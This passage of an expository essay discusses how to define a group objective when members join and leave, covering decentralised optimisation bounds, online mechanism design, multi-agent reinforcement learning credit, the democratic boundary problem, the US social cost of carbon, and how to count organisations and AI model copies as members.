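An algorithm can track the optimum only if the optimum doesn't move too far each time an agent joins or leaves. When members vote on hours and each member's cost is the squared distance from their ideal, the optimum is the mean of the ideals. On a 24-hour scale, replacing one of three members can move it by at most 8 hours, and replacing one of 1,000 by less than two minutes. *Stability of Decentralized Gradient Descent in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Hendrickx and Rabbat, 2020) shows that the optimum can move much farther with other cost functions.

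The difference lies in the condition number, κ, which is the largest curvature the cost functions may have divided by the smallest. A squared distance curves equally in all directions, so its condition number is 1. A cost function with a condition number of 100 can resemble a long, narrow valley, where the cost rises steeply across the valley and slowly along it.

Hendrickx and Rabbat assume that every agent's ideal lies within a distance of 1 from a common centre. If one of n agents is replaced by another, they prove that the optimum moves by no more than the smallest of three numbers:

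- 4 + 4√κ
- (4√κ + 2κ)/√(n − 1)
- (4κ + 2κ√κ)/n

For a condition number of 100 and 10 agents, the three numbers are 44, 80 and 240, so the bound is 44. For 1,000 agents they are 44, about 7.6 and 2.4, so the bound is 2.4.

The figure of 44 is looser than necessary. Another theorem in the same paper places the optimum within 1 + √κ = 11 of the centre, whoever the agents are, so it can't move by more than 22. With that limit, adding agents improves the guarantee only once there are about 110 of them. Even the bound for 1,000 agents is larger than 2, the greatest possible distance between two agents' ideals. Hendrickx and Rabbat also computed exact worst cases numerically and found that, for a fixed number of agents, these grew in proportion to √κ, as the bound does. They found no formula for how the worst cases shrink as agents are added, so the true worst case for large networks may be smaller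 than the bound.

A group's optimum can lie several units from the centre even when all its members' ideals lie within 1 unit, but only if there is more than one decision. With a single decision, such as hours, the optimum always lies between the lowest and highest ideals. Hendrickx and Rabbat's example therefore uses two decisions and two agents.

Suppose the residents and the company in the data-centre example choose the daily hours and the number of new machines. Compared with today, the residents want one hour less and the company wants one hour more. Each new machine is a small nuisance to both, but the new machines are quieter and faster, so each one lets the residents tolerate 0.1 hours more and the company manage with 0.1 hours less. Ten new machines would remove the conflict over hours. With a condition number of 100, both members care far more about having the right hours for the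 machines they have than about the number of machines. The joint optimum is to keep today's hours and buy 4.95 machines, although each member's ideal includes none.

Suppose a different company takes the first one's place. It has the same ideal but wants 0.1 hours more for each new machine, so that the machine doesn't sit idle. New machines then no longer bring the two sides closer together, and the joint optimum drops from about five machines to none. To predict a newcomer's effect on the group, the others therefore need to know which trade-offs it would accept as well as its ideal.

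Despite such jumps, Hendrickx and Rabbat prove that a common algorithm, decentralised gradient descent, remains stable. At each step, every agent moves down the slope of its own cost function and towards its neighbours' choices. Even if all the agents change their cost functions at every step, their choices stay within a fixed distance of the centre, provided they start within it and the steps are small enough. The bound allows larger errors when the pull towards neighbours is stronger, but the agents need a strong pull to agree closely on the optimum when nobody is joining or leaving.

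### When a departure splits the network

Suppose the residents and the company communicate only through the council. If the council leaves, each of the other two can optimise only for itself. The residents settle on 0 hours and the company on 10, while their joint optimum is 5.

In *Multi-cluster distributed optimization in open multi-agent systems over directed graphs*, Makridis, Oliva and Charalambous (2025) give each connected cluster of agents its own objective, the sum of its members' costs. In their view, agents that can no longer reach each other are no longer obliged to coordinate. If arriving agents reconnect the clusters, the objectives merge again.

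This makes sense for a team of robots that can divide into two teams and do separate jobs. It makes less sense for the data centre, which can't run for both 0 and 10 hours on the same day. The loss of the council's messages is a communications failure, and the residents and the company still belong to one group. Whether the objective should split therefore depends on whether each part of the group can carry out its own decision.

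In the OPEN-GT algorithm, each agent keeps an estimate of the whole cluster's slope and updates it from its neighbours' messages. When an agent leaves, its contribution remains in the others' estimates and would pull them towards the wrong answer unless removed. Each agent therefore expects a one-bit acknowledgement from every agent it messages. If one stops replying, the sender raises an alarm, which the agents pass on until it has had time to cross the network. All agents in the cluster then reset their slope estimates to their own current slopes.

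Each cluster is guaranteed to converge to its own optimum only if agents eventually stop joining and leaving. In a simulation with seven agents, three could come and go, and the network split whenever one particular agent was away. The network formed a single cluster during the first 80 steps and again from step 310 to step 420, but the optimum was different the second time because one agent had left and another had returned. The agents' estimates approached their cluster's optimum while membership was stable, with occasional spikes after a change.

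### How close agents can stay to a moving optimum

Deplano and colleagues' algorithm, Open ADMM, has a guarantee that applies to networks that keep changing. ADMM stands for the alternating direction method of multipliers, a standard way to break up a large optimisation problem. Each agent repeatedly solves a small problem that balances its own cost against a penalty for deviating from the values its neighbours' messages suggest. A new agent starts from the value that minimises its own cost. Because the step sizes stay constant, the whole network doesn't have to restart after a change.

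The guarantee concerns the distance between the agents' choices and the current optimum, which says more about today's performance than an average over the past. In the long run, the typical agent's error is at most

√n × (σ + ω)/(1 − θ).

Here n is the number of agents, σ is the furthest the optimum can move in one step, and ω is the greatest distance between any agent's ideal and the optimum. The number θ is smaller when the algorithm converges quickly and the network shrinks slowly. If the membership and the costs stop changing, the error falls to zero.

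The guarantee also requires that the network not shrink too fast. If the algorithm removes 10% of the remaining error at each step when the membership is fixed, the network must lose less than 19% of its agents in any one step. The data centre loses a third of its members when the company leaves, so its algorithm would have to remove more than 18% of the remaining error at each step.

The theorem establishes that errors can't build up indefinitely in a network of limited size, however long agents keep joining and leaving, but its bound is too loose to be much use as an estimate of the error. In one simulation, about 200 agents tracked the average of signals that all lay between 0 and 5. Even under the most favourable assumption about the speed of convergence, the formula allows an error of about 74. The actual error was far smaller, and Deplano and colleagues call the bound quite conservative.

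A shared budget adds a further difficulty, because a departing agent may take its share with it. Monnoyer de Galland and colleagues study devices that must together supply a fixed amount of energy. At random times, two neighbouring devices compare marginal costs, and the one with the higher marginal cost passes some of its load to the other, so the total stays the same. When a device is replaced, they assume that the new one takes over its predecessor's load, which keeps the total correct but may suit the new device badly. Without this assumption, the network would need a second process to restore the total after each change. They prove that the expected error converges to a steady level and describe a trade-off between fast convergence and robustness to replacements.

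### Federated learning on phones that come and go

In federated learning, many devices train one shared model without handing over their data, and a central server usually combines their updates. Open ADMM can do something similar without a server, and Deplano and colleagues use phones as an example. Each phone's cost function is the model's average error on that phone's own data. The owner benefits from taking part because one phone's data is limited and unrepresentative. But the phone may drop out to save battery, or because the model already works well enough for its owner.

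The test used a classification task with synthetic data, in a network where agents arrived and left at random. The error is the squared size of the agents' combined gradient at their average model, which is zero at the optimum. The table gives this error averaged over the second half of each run and across ten runs.

| Average arrivals per step, and average departures per step | Average error |
|---|---|
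| 0.1 | 0.0007 |
| 1 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 1.7 |

A thousandfold increase in turnover raised the error about 2,500-fold, but the error stayed bounded even at the highest rate. In another test, arrivals and departures gradually became rarer, and the agents reached the optimum after about 800 steps. When a new agent arrived about 50 steps later, the error rose briefly and then returned to zero.

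These errors are measured against the instantaneous objective, which is a questionable target for phones. A phone with a flat battery has left the network, but its owner may still use the model the next morning. Offline agents therefore still matter in this case, but an algorithm that perfectly tracks the instantaneous optimum would leave them out.

The running objective includes these owners, but it weights them by how often their phones are connected. Suppose 100 new phones are online 80% of the time and 100 old phones 20% of the time. The model has one setting, and each phone's loss is the squared distance between that setting and the phone's best value, which is 0 for new phones and 10 for old ones. The running optimum is then 2, whereas counting all owners equally would give 5. The designers could restore 5 by dividing each phone's loss by the share of time it is online, but they would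 need to know that share. The model would also fluctuate more, because each old phone would count four times as much as a new one whenever it was connected.

Phones that leave because the model already suits their owners cause a different distortion. The phones that remain are the ones the model suits least, so the instantaneous objective shifts towards them. That may improve the model for them, but it can also make it worse for the owners who left, who may then return. The algorithm's output therefore changes the membership, whereas the theorems above take each arrival and departure as given.

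### Why self-interested agents are harder

Research on open networks now also covers control and decision-making, which Wen, Luan and Fang (2026) briefly review in *Distributed control and decision-making algorithms for open multi-agent systems*. In all the algorithms above, the agents cooperate to minimise the sum of their cost functions, and a newcomer adds one term to that sum without changing the others. When agents pursue their own interests and affect one another, a newcomer can change everybody's cost function.

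Suppose two AI companies draw power from the same line, and each chooses its own hours. Each hour is worth 12 minus the total hours the two companies use, because heavy use raises the price of electricity. If one company uses 4 hours, the other earns q × (8 − q) from using q hours, which is highest at q = 4. Both therefore use 4 hours and earn 16 each, which is an equilibrium because neither can gain by changing only its own hours.

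If a third company joins, the new equilibrium is 3 hours each. An existing company's rivals now use 6 hours in total, so it earns q × (6 − q), which is 9 at equilibrium. Nothing inside the company has changed and it still wants only profit, but the formula linking its hours to its profit is different. An algorithm that stored each company's old formula and added one for the newcomer would get the wrong answer.

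The equilibrium also doesn't maximise the companies' total profit. With either two or three companies, total profit is highest, at 36, when they use the line for 6 hours altogether. At equilibrium, two companies earn 32 between them and three earn 27. The most profitable total use of the line therefore stays at 6 hours when the third company joins, while the total the companies choose rises from 8 hours to 9.

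## Planning ahead for members who have not yet arrived

The algorithms for open networks react to arrivals and departures after they happen. A planner who knows how likely such changes are can prepare for them and keep a single objective throughout. This is the best case for a fixed objective in an open system. The planner treats membership as part of the state of the world. Just as a farmer who doesn't know whether it will rain can still maximise expected profit, a planner who doesn't know who will join can maximise expected value to the members.

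### One function for every membership

The objective is an expected discounted sum:

J = the expected value of [the sum of γᵗ × r_i(s_t, a_t) over all periods t and all members i in N_t]

The reward r_i(s_t, a_t) is the value of decision a_t to member i when the state of the world is s_t. The state includes the membership set N_t, so only the members present in a period add to that period's total. The discount factor γ is the same for everyone. The expected value averages over every possible course of events, including every pattern of arrivals and departures, weighted by probability.

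The planner looks for the best policy, which assigns a decision to every state. J ranks policies, and the ranking doesn't change when a member joins or leaves, because each policy already covers that case. If a member's reward is minus its squared cost, the best policy for the data centre's hours follows the instantaneous optimum, so planning ahead doesn't help here. It helps only when today's decision limits tomorrow's, for example by using up a budget.

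*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) gets the same effect with a fixed list of agents. An agent that hasn't arrived yet, or has left, is in an "inactive state" in which every decision is worth nothing to it. The sum then always covers the whole list, and the open system becomes a closed one with some inactive members. This works only if the list includes everyone who might ever join.

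### Keeping a place for a hospital

Suppose the data centre has the budget for one large outside job, either this year or next. A laboratory that is already a member needs its results this year, and they are worth €12,000 to it. A hospital has a 0.5 probability of joining next year, and its job would be worth €20,000. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the budget for the hospital is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × €20,000 = €9,000, so the planner runs the laboratory's job.

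If the laboratory's job were worth only 6, the planner would keep the budget for the hospital, and half the time it would go unused. Under an objective that counted only this year's members, the planner would never take that risk. If the hospital's chance of joining were below one third, the laboratory's job should go ahead.

### Why members report honestly

So far the planner has known what the job is worth. In practice the laboratory has to report it, and a laboratory with a job worth 6 could get the place by claiming 12. Online mechanism design studies rules that remove such temptations when participants come and go. Parkes and Singh (2003), in *An MDP-Based Approach to Online Mechanism Design*, propose the following procedure:

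1. On arrival, each member reports its arrival time, its departure time and what each possible series of decisions would be worth to it.
2. The planner combines the reports with the known probabilities of future arrivals and finds the policy with the highest expected total. She works backwards, starting with the best decision for each state in the last period.
3. She repeats the calculation without the member. The difference between the two totals is the member's marginal contribution.
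4. The member pays the value it reported for the planner's actual decisions, minus its marginal contribution.

The expected total is 12 with the laboratory and 9 without it. The laboratory's marginal contribution is therefore 3, so it pays 9, which is what the planner expected to gain by waiting for the hospital. If the laboratory's job were worth 6 and it claimed 12, it would pay 9 and lose 3. If the job were worth 12 and it claimed 8, it would miss out on the place and a gain of 3.

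The same reasoning covers any number of members. A member's expected gain is its own true value plus everyone else's value, minus the best total without it, which its report can't affect. The first two amounts add up to J. The planner maximises J if the report is true, so a false report can only lead her to a policy with a lower J.

Members might also lie about when they arrived. Suppose the laboratory's job could wait and would still be worth 12 next year. The best plan is then to wait, and to run the hospital's job if the hospital comes or the laboratory's if it doesn't. The expected total is 0.9 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 12) = 14.4, and the laboratory's contribution is 5.4. But if the planner had to accept or refuse each member on arrival, she would accept the laboratory and charge it 9, leaving it with a gain of 3. The laboratory would do better to hide until next year and take the place free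 if no hospital appeared, for an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.5 × 12 = 5.4. Parkes and Singh therefore require that the planner be able to stall.

Their payments give the waiting laboratory exactly 5.4 whatever happens, so if the hospital takes the place, the planner pays the laboratory 5.4. Bergemann and Välimäki's mechanism instead charges each member in each period for the cost it imposes on the others. Under that mechanism, the laboratory pays nothing and gets either 10.8 in today's terms or nothing, which also averages 5.4. *Efficient Mechanisms with Dynamic Populations and Dynamic Types* (Cavallo, Parkes and Singh, 2009) shows that the two methods give members the same amount on average if their values don't change.

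A member often imposes a cost on others only by delaying them. Suppose three members are waiting with jobs worth 30, 20 and 10, and the centre can now run one job a year. In a one-off auction for a single place, the first member would pay 20. Here the first member pays 2.9, because running that job first delays the other two by a year and so reduces their combined value from 29 to 26.1. The second member pays 1 and the third pays nothing. A member who can no longer affect any decision neither pays nor receives anything, so the planner keeps no accounts for former members. Bergemann and Välimäki prove that, if members' preferences are varied enough, no other efficient mechanism both has this property and makes honesty and continued participation worthwhile in every period.

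Their mechanism also allows values to change as members learn more. Honesty is a member's best choice whatever the others currently know, provided the others are honest too. In Parkes and Singh's version, honesty is best only on average. Cavallo and colleagues extend the later mechanism to members who are temporarily out of contact and can neither report nor pay. Arrival and departure are a special case of this. They require that past arrivals affect future ones only through the planner's actions. This rules out word of mouth, where one hospital's arrival makes the next more likely.

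### Robot teams with a shared reward

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error, use a similar objective, but usually with a single team reward instead of a sum of members' rewards. The designers choose this reward, so it is an external objective, and they don't need to elicit the agents' preferences.

Cooperating with unfamiliar teammates, known as ad hoc teamwork, is a harder problem. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces research on it to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken. In open ad hoc teamwork, teammates may also arrive or leave during the task. *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes this open version with one fixed reward function and a set of probabilities for the next state and which robots will be present in it, given the current state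 and the robots' actions.

The training method HOLA was tested on a pursuit task in which drones or four-legged robots had to catch evaders that moved twice as fast. Pursuers joined or left during a chase, and some used strategies that the learning robots had never met. The reward counted captures and subtracted penalties for violations such as collisions. HOLA uses Shapley values to estimate how much each practice partner contributes to teams of different sizes, then has the learning robots practise most with the weakest partners.

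In obstacle layouts absent from training, HOLA's drones had a capture rate of about 85% and a collision rate of about 14%, compared with about 73% and 24% for drones trained by self-play, with copies of themselves. HOLA's capture rate was lower in the familiar layout, at about 73%. Li and colleagues attribute this to that layout having fewer obstacles against which to corner an evader. The task was harder for the four-legged robots. In the new layouts, HOLA had a capture rate of 62.6% and a collision rate of 33.0%, while a standard method called MAPPO had a capture rate about 6 percentage points lower and a collision rate of 31.8%. Which method is better depends on the penalty for a collision, so the designers still had to choose how much a collision should count relative to a capture.

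The experiment is good evidence that one fixed reward can guide a team while its membership changes. It is weaker evidence about systems like the data centre, because every newcomer shared the goal of catching the evader, even when its strategy was unfamiliar.

### Credit for agents that leave early

A shared reward may arrive after the agent that earned it has gone. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Teng and colleagues, 2021) calls this posthumous credit assignment. In the paper's game Dungeon Escape, five agents are locked in with a dragon that carries the key. One agent must run into the dragon, and the collision removes both from the game and leaves the key for the others. The team gets its reward when an agent reaches the door, but the one that ran into the dragon is no longer there to learn from it.

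Agents that learned separately using an algorithm called PPO escaped about half the time, when one of them bumped into the dragon by accident. They did worse as training continued because they learned to avoid the dragon.

The usual remedy is to keep a placeholder for each departed agent until the game ends, so that the later reward still reaches that agent. Placeholders slow learning. In a simple test, a neural network learning to average up to ten numbers, with placeholders for any missing ones, took longer to learn when more numbers could be missing. The designers must also know the maximum number of agents in advance.

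During training, Cohen and colleagues' method, MA-POCA, uses a critic network to forecast the team's future reward from the currently active agents alone, without placeholders. When an agent sacrifices itself, the forecast for the remaining team rises, and the method credits that rise to the agent's last action. To separate one agent's contribution from its teammates', the method compares the result with the forecast for that agent's average action, holding the others' actions fixed. Parkes and Singh's payments use a similar comparison, but remove the whole member and not only its choice of action. Their method also uses a forecast, to settle a member's payment before all the consequences of its presence are known.

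In Dungeon Escape and a second game where agents create new teammates, MA-POCA learned much faster than a similar method that used placeholders, though the placeholder method eventually found the best strategy too.

Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025), in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, studied the same problem in a simulated wildfire with three firefighting agents. They trained two standard algorithms for 160,000 episodes each. Average reward fell when agents could drop out to recharge or repair equipment, and fell most when fires and equipment changed as well. They attribute this to misassigned credit, but reward would fall somewhat even with perfect learning, since an absent firefighter can't put out fires. The unstable learning curves are better evidence for their explanation than the drop in reward.

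Teams of language models have a version of this problem even when no member leaves. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the example of a system whose agents take up to 1,500 coordinated steps. A single reward at the end reveals little about any one step, and sharing it equally gives a decisive message the same credit as a routine one.

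### What the planner must know in advance

Payments make members' rewards comparable by expressing them in money. The hospital's 20 is the amount it would pay, so a poor hospital with the same patients would count for less. The planner could multiply the poor hospital's value by a weight, but J doesn't determine what that weight should be. J also needs a common discount factor, because the group may abandon its own plans without one.

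The arrival probabilities the planner uses affect whether members report honestly, as well as how efficient the plan is. Suppose the laboratory can wait, and the planner gives the hospital a 50% chance of joining, but the laboratory has heard that the chance is 90%. Under Bergemann and Välimäki's payments, an honest laboratory expects to gain only 0.9 × 0.1 × 12 = 1.08. If it claims that its job is worth 17, the planner runs the job at once and charges 9, and the laboratory gains 3. The lie reduces the true expected total from about 17.3 to 12. Parkes and Singh acknowledge that a real planner will often have incomplete and inaccurate probabilities, and that most real problems will be too large to solve exactly.

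A planner can learn some of this along the way. In *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems* (2026), agents estimate the rewards of a fixed list of options while other agents come and go. The system scores each option by combining its average rewards for the currently active agents. If all agents had the same rewards, a change in their number would scale every option's score equally, so the best option would not change. Learning is harder when newcomers have different rewards from the agents already there.

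J also assigns a reward of zero to anyone who is absent. This doesn't affect the ranking of policies if arrivals and departures don't depend on the planner's decisions, because adding 100 to every present member's reward would then raise every policy's score by the same amount. If decisions do affect who joins or leaves, the choice of zero matters, as it did in the comparison of the data centre's best totals with and without the company. With squared costs, J would favour policies that drive dissatisfied members away.

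The hardest requirement to meet is a complete list of the kinds of member that might arrive. Parkes and Singh's planner needs a probability for every type. Saleh Abadi and Soh had to fix their system's size in advance, which they call a workaround. MA-POCA can handle any number of agents, but the mathematical model behind it still assumes a known maximum. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) lists adapting to new types of teammate, with their own abilities and preferences, as an open problem, and *PLATO* leaves changes in agents' goals to future work.

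Suppose the planner expects only members with jobs to run. The laboratory's job is worth 6, so she keeps the budget for the hospital. Next year the hospital joins, and so does a school whose pupils can't concentrate while the extra machines are on, a harm worth 25. Members report only what each job is worth to them, and Parkes and Singh assume that no value is negative, so the school can only report 0. The planner runs the hospital's job for a gain of 20, but the true total is −5 once the harm to the school is counted. She would have done better to run the laboratory's job the year before, but she gave zero probability to a member like the school, so no amount of evidence about hospitals and laboratories would have led her to expect one.

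She can add harms to the form, but then the payment rule charges the school 20 for quiet, because the hospital loses 20 when the school is present. Whether the school should pay for quiet or the hospital should pay for noise depends on their rights, which J doesn't specify. She could also add a type called "other" and hold some budget in reserve, but she would have to guess how much such a member would gain or lose from each decision.

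After any of these repairs, the planner still uses the same rule, adding up the expected rewards of whoever is present, but it ranks the policies differently. Keeping the budget for the hospital was the best policy under the old list, but it is worse than running the laboratory's job once the list includes a school that is likely enough to come.

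## Who counts as a member, and what counts as one

The school was on the planner's revised list only because somebody decided that its pupils' concentration should count. She could instead have treated it as a neighbour outside the set, affected by the noise, and none of the formulas so far determines which she should choose. Even when everyone agrees that an actor belongs in the set, they may disagree about whether to count it once or several times.

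### The boundary problem

Suppose two villages downstream heat their greenhouses with the data centre's warm waste water, and each wants the centre to run for 8 hours a day. If both became members, the mean of the five ideals would be 5.6 hours instead of 4. The residents and the council vote against admitting them, because 5.6 is further from what they want, and the company votes in favour, so the motion fails by two votes to one. If the villages could vote too, it would pass by three to two. Each group of voters would choose itself as the membership, and a vote on which group should decide would raise the same question of who can vote.

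Political theorists call the question of who counts as a member the boundary problem. Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost entirely neglected it, and Frederick Whelan, who named it in 1983, thought democratic theory could not solve it. Asking a second body to choose the voters doesn't help, because somebody must first choose the members of that body. In the dispute over Irish independence, a majority on the whole island and a majority in its north-east wanted different things, so a referendum could have settled the matter only among people who already agreed where to hold it.

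Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* describes three main answers. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone a decision affects, and the all-subjected principle gives one to everyone who is subject to it. The affinity principle gives a say to people who share national, social or cultural ties, which in practice usually means keeping existing borders. In the data centre example, the all-affected principle includes the villages, and the optimum becomes 5.6 hours. The all-subjected principle excludes them if the centre's charter binds only the three present members, so the optimum stays at 4 hours. The affinity principle might also exclude the company if its owners and managers live abroad, and the optimum would then be 1 hour.

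The all-affected principle is itself circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the group decides. If the three members decide alone, they choose 4 hours, hardly any warm water reaches the greenhouses, and the members can say that the villages had no stake. If the villages take part, the group chooses 5.6 hours and a useful amount of warm water reaches the greenhouses. The group could avoid this circularity by including everyone whom any possible option might affect, but that would include almost everybody. Goodin (2011) argues in *Democratically Binding* that in an ideal world a democracy could justifiably place no limit on who votes, although it should still limit what they vote about. Even then, it isn't obvious why somebody with a trivial stake should have the same weight as somebody who can't sleep.

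*Defining the demos* (2012) objects that democracy is about people acting together, so only agents can have a vote, and many beings with interests are not agents. A baby near the data centre has an interest in quiet but can't take part in a decision. The paper would shift attention from who decides to what the deciders may permissibly do. For the villages, this could mean a limit on how much the centre may change the river's temperature, but no vote. The objection is weaker against a global objective than against a rule about who can vote, because a group can add a term for the baby's sleep without giving the baby a vote. But somebody then has to choose the term and its weight on the baby's behalf.

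The all-subjected principle is easier to apply, since a group usually knows whom its rules bind. Its main weakness is that outsiders get no say when a group harms them without giving them orders, as when a town pipes its sewage over the border. Membership also depends on earlier decisions, because the council could make the villages members by extending a by-law to them.

Existing borders are practical because everyone knows them before the decision. But they came from wars, marriages and land sales, which are poor reasons for giving one person's sleep a weight of 1 and another's a weight of 0. Most groups use them anyway because they need some list of members to start.

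### Standing in the design of AI

Baum (2020) raises the same issue for proposals to make an AI system follow the aggregate views of society. One such proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have the system do roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Baum argues that society has no single aggregate view, because the result depends on decisions about whose views to include (standing), how to identify those views (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation).

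Designers have to decide who has standing, meaning whose views count, before they can measure those views. Telling the system to consult society doesn't avoid this choice, because someone still has to specify whom to consult. Designers often make the choice without noticing. For example, if a developer hires all its annotators for preference training through one website, only that website's users have standing.

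The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that, because people disagree about morality, designers should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs can endorse, instead of trying to identify the true ones. Designers must then also decide whose endorsement matters. They might count the system's users, the citizens of one country, or everyone alive and perhaps people not yet born.

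In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum considers people who try to change the result by changing the inputs. They could alter the society whose values the system aggregates, through fertility policy or genocide. Baum does not regard all manipulation as bad, and says that ethics is needed to tell the good kinds from the bad. This is a problem for proposals that rely on aggregation to supply the ethics.

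### The social cost of carbon

The United States government has repeatedly changed who counts in an official objective. The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the harm from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. Agencies have used it to value the emissions a regulation would prevent and compare that value with the regulation's cost.

The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) recounts the history. In 2010 a federal working group published estimates that counted harm anywhere in the world. In 2017 President Trump disbanded the group, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used similar models to estimate only the harm within the United States. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020) that the domestic estimates were about seven times lower. The table gives GAO's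 figures in 2018 dollars, with a 3% discount rate in both columns.

| Year of emission | Harm worldwide, per ton | Harm in the United States, per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $50 | $7 |
| 2030 | $60 | $8 |
| 2040 | $72 | $9 |
| 2050 | $82 | $11 |

Suppose a regulation cost industry $30 for every ton of emissions it prevented in 2020. It brought a net gain of $20 a ton if worldwide harm counts, but a net loss of $23 a ton if only domestic harm counts. The climate and the cost of compliance are the same in both calculations.

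Supporters of the worldwide figure argue that harm abroad also affects Americans, and that other countries may cut their own emissions if the United States does. Opponents doubt that other countries would fully reciprocate and think federal analysis should focus on domestic effects. Both of the supporters' arguments are compatible with counting only Americans as members, so people can agree on who the members are and still disagree about how far the effects on them extend. If a drought abroad raises American food prices, for example, the higher prices belong in a domestic estimate too. The claim that a foreign farmer's loss matters in itself is a different argument, about who has standing.

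President Biden restored the worldwide estimates in 2021, and in 2023 EPA published much higher ones, from $140 to $380 a ton for emissions in 2030. President Trump withdrew the working group's estimates again in January 2025. Clark, then the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, followed with a memorandum to federal agencies, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark 2025). He told them to consider greenhouse gases only as far as the law plainly requires, and only domestic effects unless the law demands more. If they had to estimate emissions, he told them not to put a dollar value on the harm, because the uncertainties were too great. He expected the cases that needed a dollar value to be "few to none".

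Going from a domestic estimate to no estimate changes the boundary again. A domestic estimate gives foreigners' climate losses a weight of zero. If an agency adds up a regulation's costs and benefits in dollars without pricing climate harm, Americans' climate losses also get a weight of zero. Omitting the price has the same effect on the total as an estimate of zero, which is lower than any of the official estimates for a single year. Clark's point about uncertainty is still fair, since those estimates have ranged from a few dollars to a few hundred.

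EPA has since followed this approach in major decisions. In February 2026 it rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and the vehicle standards that depended on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) compares EPA's analysis of this decision with its analyses of the standards it adopted in 2024. EPA had expected the 2024 standards to prevent about 8.2 billion tons of emissions by 2055, with net benefits of about $2.3 trillion. It expected removing them to add about 8.3 billion tons, with effects ranging from a net cost of $180 billion to a net benefit of $920 billion. Three of its four scenarios for removal showed a net benefit, so by EPA's figures both adopting the standards and removing them would probably leave the country better off.

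This could not have happened if the same objective had scored both decisions under the same conditions. The 2024 analyses put a money value on climate harm and on the health effects of other pollutants, and the 2026 analysis did neither. Assumptions about fuel prices, tax credits and other factors also changed, so the boundary explains only part of the difference. At the 2030 values in the table, 8,300 million tons come to about $66 billion of domestic harm or $500 billion of worldwide harm, which gives a rough idea of the boundary's effect.

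In September 2026, EPA also repealed most of the 2024 carbon rules for power plants. EPA (2026) put the savings at more than $300 billion. The National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) gives November 16 as the repeal's effective date and describes a further proposal to remove the remaining greenhouse gas requirements. By contrast, the research institute Resources for the Future estimates in *Losing the Endangerment Finding* that repealing the standards for cars will cost Americans more than $800 billion over about 25 years, and that the costs of the power-plant repeal could exceed its benefits by about $1.5 trillion.

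The procedure stayed much the same over these sixteen years, with each administration able to revise the guidance it inherited. The rule changed in 2017, 2021 and 2025, although too few people had joined or left the country to explain these changes.

### Companies, owners and staff

Once a group has agreed on who belongs, it still has to decide how to count them. The AI company in the data centre has owners, who want it to make a profit, and staff, who want it to stay in business. Suppose the company, its owners and its staff all register as separate members, and each asks for 10 hours. If the other two members ask for 0 and 2 hours, the mean is 6.4, the same as if the company were one member with a weight of 3.

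| Members asking for 10 hours | Best hours | Company's squared cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 36.0 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 20.3 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.98 | 0.0003 |

Whether this is double counting depends on whether the three have separate interests. If the company earns €100 and pays it all to its owners, adding the company's gain to the owners' gain gives €200, though only €100 exists. A wage of €50, by contrast, is a loss to the company and a gain to the worker, so the two cancel out and nothing is counted twice. An employee who lives next to the data centre may also belong to the residents' group, but her sleep and her job are two interests, so counting each once is not double counting.

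One remedy is to count only the people behind each organisation. That would remove the overlap between the company and its owners, but it would also split other members into many. If the residents' group, which has so far counted as one member, became 40 separate households that each wanted 0 hours, the optimum would fall from 4 hours to about 17 minutes. The company's opponents could fairly describe this as counting people equally, and the company could fairly reply that 40 households with a mild dislike of noise now outweigh the main reason for having a data centre. Giving each member equal weight is therefore not neutral, because the optimum depends on what counts as a member.

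The group could instead keep three blocs with fixed weights and let each bloc divide its weight among as many names as it likes. The company, its owners and its staff would then each have a third of a vote, and the optimum would return to 4. This works as long as the group can tell which names belong to which bloc.

### One model or thousands of copies

An AI developer can train a model once and then run thousands of copies at the same time. A copy may exist only for the few minutes a task takes. If every copy of the company's negotiating agent could register as a member, the company could reach the last row of the table in an afternoon. Counting each model once would prevent this, but developers adapt one model into many versions, and somebody would have to decide how different two versions must be to count separately.

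How many members the copies count as depends on why the group consults them. A thousand copies that each act for a different household represent a thousand interests, though they may have little more than one opinion among them. Three different models working for one company represent one interest, but might offer three partly independent opinions on, say, how much the river will warm.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) studies opinions that come from copies. (A Sybil is one of several identities that belong to a single participant.) In an experiment with more than 20,000 calls, a language-model agent read invented documents and reported what they implied about an unknown quantity. A simple method then combined the reports as if they were independent. With one report from one source, the method's stated range contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports from the same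 source, that fell to 26%, because the method counted repeated information as further confirmation and its estimates became far too confident. When Bara held the number of reports constant but drew them from 16 separate sources, the overconfidence disappeared.

The copies also tended to make the same mistakes when they read the same document, with a correlation of about 0.72 between their errors. A formula that Bara discusses, and credits to Wu, shows how little such copies add. If the errors of m reports all have correlation ρ with one another, together the reports are worth

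m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones. With ρ at 0.7, 32 reports are worth about 1.4, and no number of further copies can raise this above 1/0.7, or about 1.43. For opinions, then, there is a principled way to count copies, provided someone knows the correlation. There is no matching formula for interests, because agreement between two members doesn't make either one's interest smaller.

### The agents on Moltbook

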